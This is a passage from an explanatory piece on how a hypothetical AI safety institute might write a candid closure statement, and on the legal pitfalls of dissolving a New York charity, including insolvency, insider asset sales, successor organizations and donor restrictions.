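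There are real objections to candor. A developer named in the statement might sue, details of a dangerous finding could help someone misuse it, and lobbyists might quote the statement as proof that AI safety work is worthless. A lawyer can check the claims about companies, and the institute can send dangerous details privately to those who need them. It can't stop lobbyists from quoting it, but it can state its conclusion so narrowly that a misleading quotation is easy to correct. For example:

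> The institute will stop work on June 30, 2027. Three developers trained more capable models on tests we published. We estimate that our work now does about as much harm as good, and that our staff and money would be more useful elsewhere. We considered testing models only in private, but could not find enough governments willing to pay for it. Four directors voted to close and two voted against. We advise other groups not to publish tests that developers can train on, but we still think developers' models need independent testing.

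The full statement should include the evidence, the outside reviewer's estimate, the dissenting directors' reasons and what would have changed the majority's mind. It should also list who will get the money, how much they will get, and any ties between the recipients and the directors. It should say what will happen to the tests and data, and whom readers can ask about them after the institute closes.

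Arkose's closing statement did several of these things well. It gave results, said which resources would stay online and named a contact. It also said that outreach like its own carried risks, but didn't explain what they were, which is what a successor would most need to know.

The public statement must also match what the directors tell officials. If they blame a lack of funds in public but cite harm in their letter to California's attorney general, they will damage their credibility with both audiences. They should also be careful with celebrations. Closure guides recommend them, and staff deserve thanks, but a press release full of achievements would distract readers from the warning.

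### How closures go wrong

The most common danger is probably waiting too long to close. An insolvent New York charity can no longer use the procedure above. It must go to court and notify its creditors, and its officers and directors can become personally liable for unpaid wages and payroll taxes, even if employees agreed to wait for their pay. The early sign is that unrestricted money has fallen below the closing budget while the board is still discussing its next grant application. Paying salaries out of a restricted gift is a much later and more serious sign.

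Some boards stop operating without formally dissolving the organization. The staff leave and nobody files anything, but the legal entity keeps its name and obligations. It must still file a yearly return or notice with the federal government, and it loses its tax exemption if it misses three in a row. A closure is already going wrong if no one can say who is responsible for the next filing.

Insiders may also buy assets for less than they are worth. If a director's new company bought computers and software worth $400,000 for $50,000, the charity would lose $350,000, though the director might present the sale as a convenient way to clear the office. *N.Y. Not-for-Profit Corporation Law Section 510*, as published by Public.Law, requires charities to get approval from the attorney general or a court for major sales, but a smaller sale made before the dissolution might not need it. The Massachusetts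 Attorney General's Office expects a charity selling nearly all its assets to establish their market value, by appraisal or other means, and to find a buyer who is "preferably unrelated". Any board can adopt both standards. A board should worry if there has been only one bidder, or if the person setting the price hopes to work for the buyer.

The same team can reopen under a new name. The IRS, the federal tax agency, requires a dissolving charity to name on Schedule N any officer, director or key employee who will govern, control or have a financial interest in the organization that receives its assets, but such a tie does not by itself block the transfer. A board also can't count on a court to reject a recipient because it is new. Hemenway & Barnes' *Eleanor Evans to Discuss Hendrickson Decision and Nonprofit Dissolutions in Massachusetts* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the state's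 highest court let a dissolving charity send its assets to a newly formed foundation in another state over the attorney general's objection. After a closure for harm, outsiders should be suspicious if the main recipient was founded in the same month as the vote, or if departing staff won't say what they are doing next.

Donors' conditions are easy to overlook because the people who negotiated them may have left years ago. Warning signs include a plan that lists the institute's $12 million as a single sum and a gift agreement that nobody can find. New York requires the plan to identify each restriction, and charities should attach the gift agreement and a letter in which the recipient accepts its terms. If a supporter dies in 2035, after the institute closes, and has left it money in an old will, New York law passes the gift to the organization that took over the institute's assets, which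 must use it as the donor intended. The directors should ask supporters to update their wills, because otherwise a gift meant to make AI safer could fund the work that the institute closed to stop.
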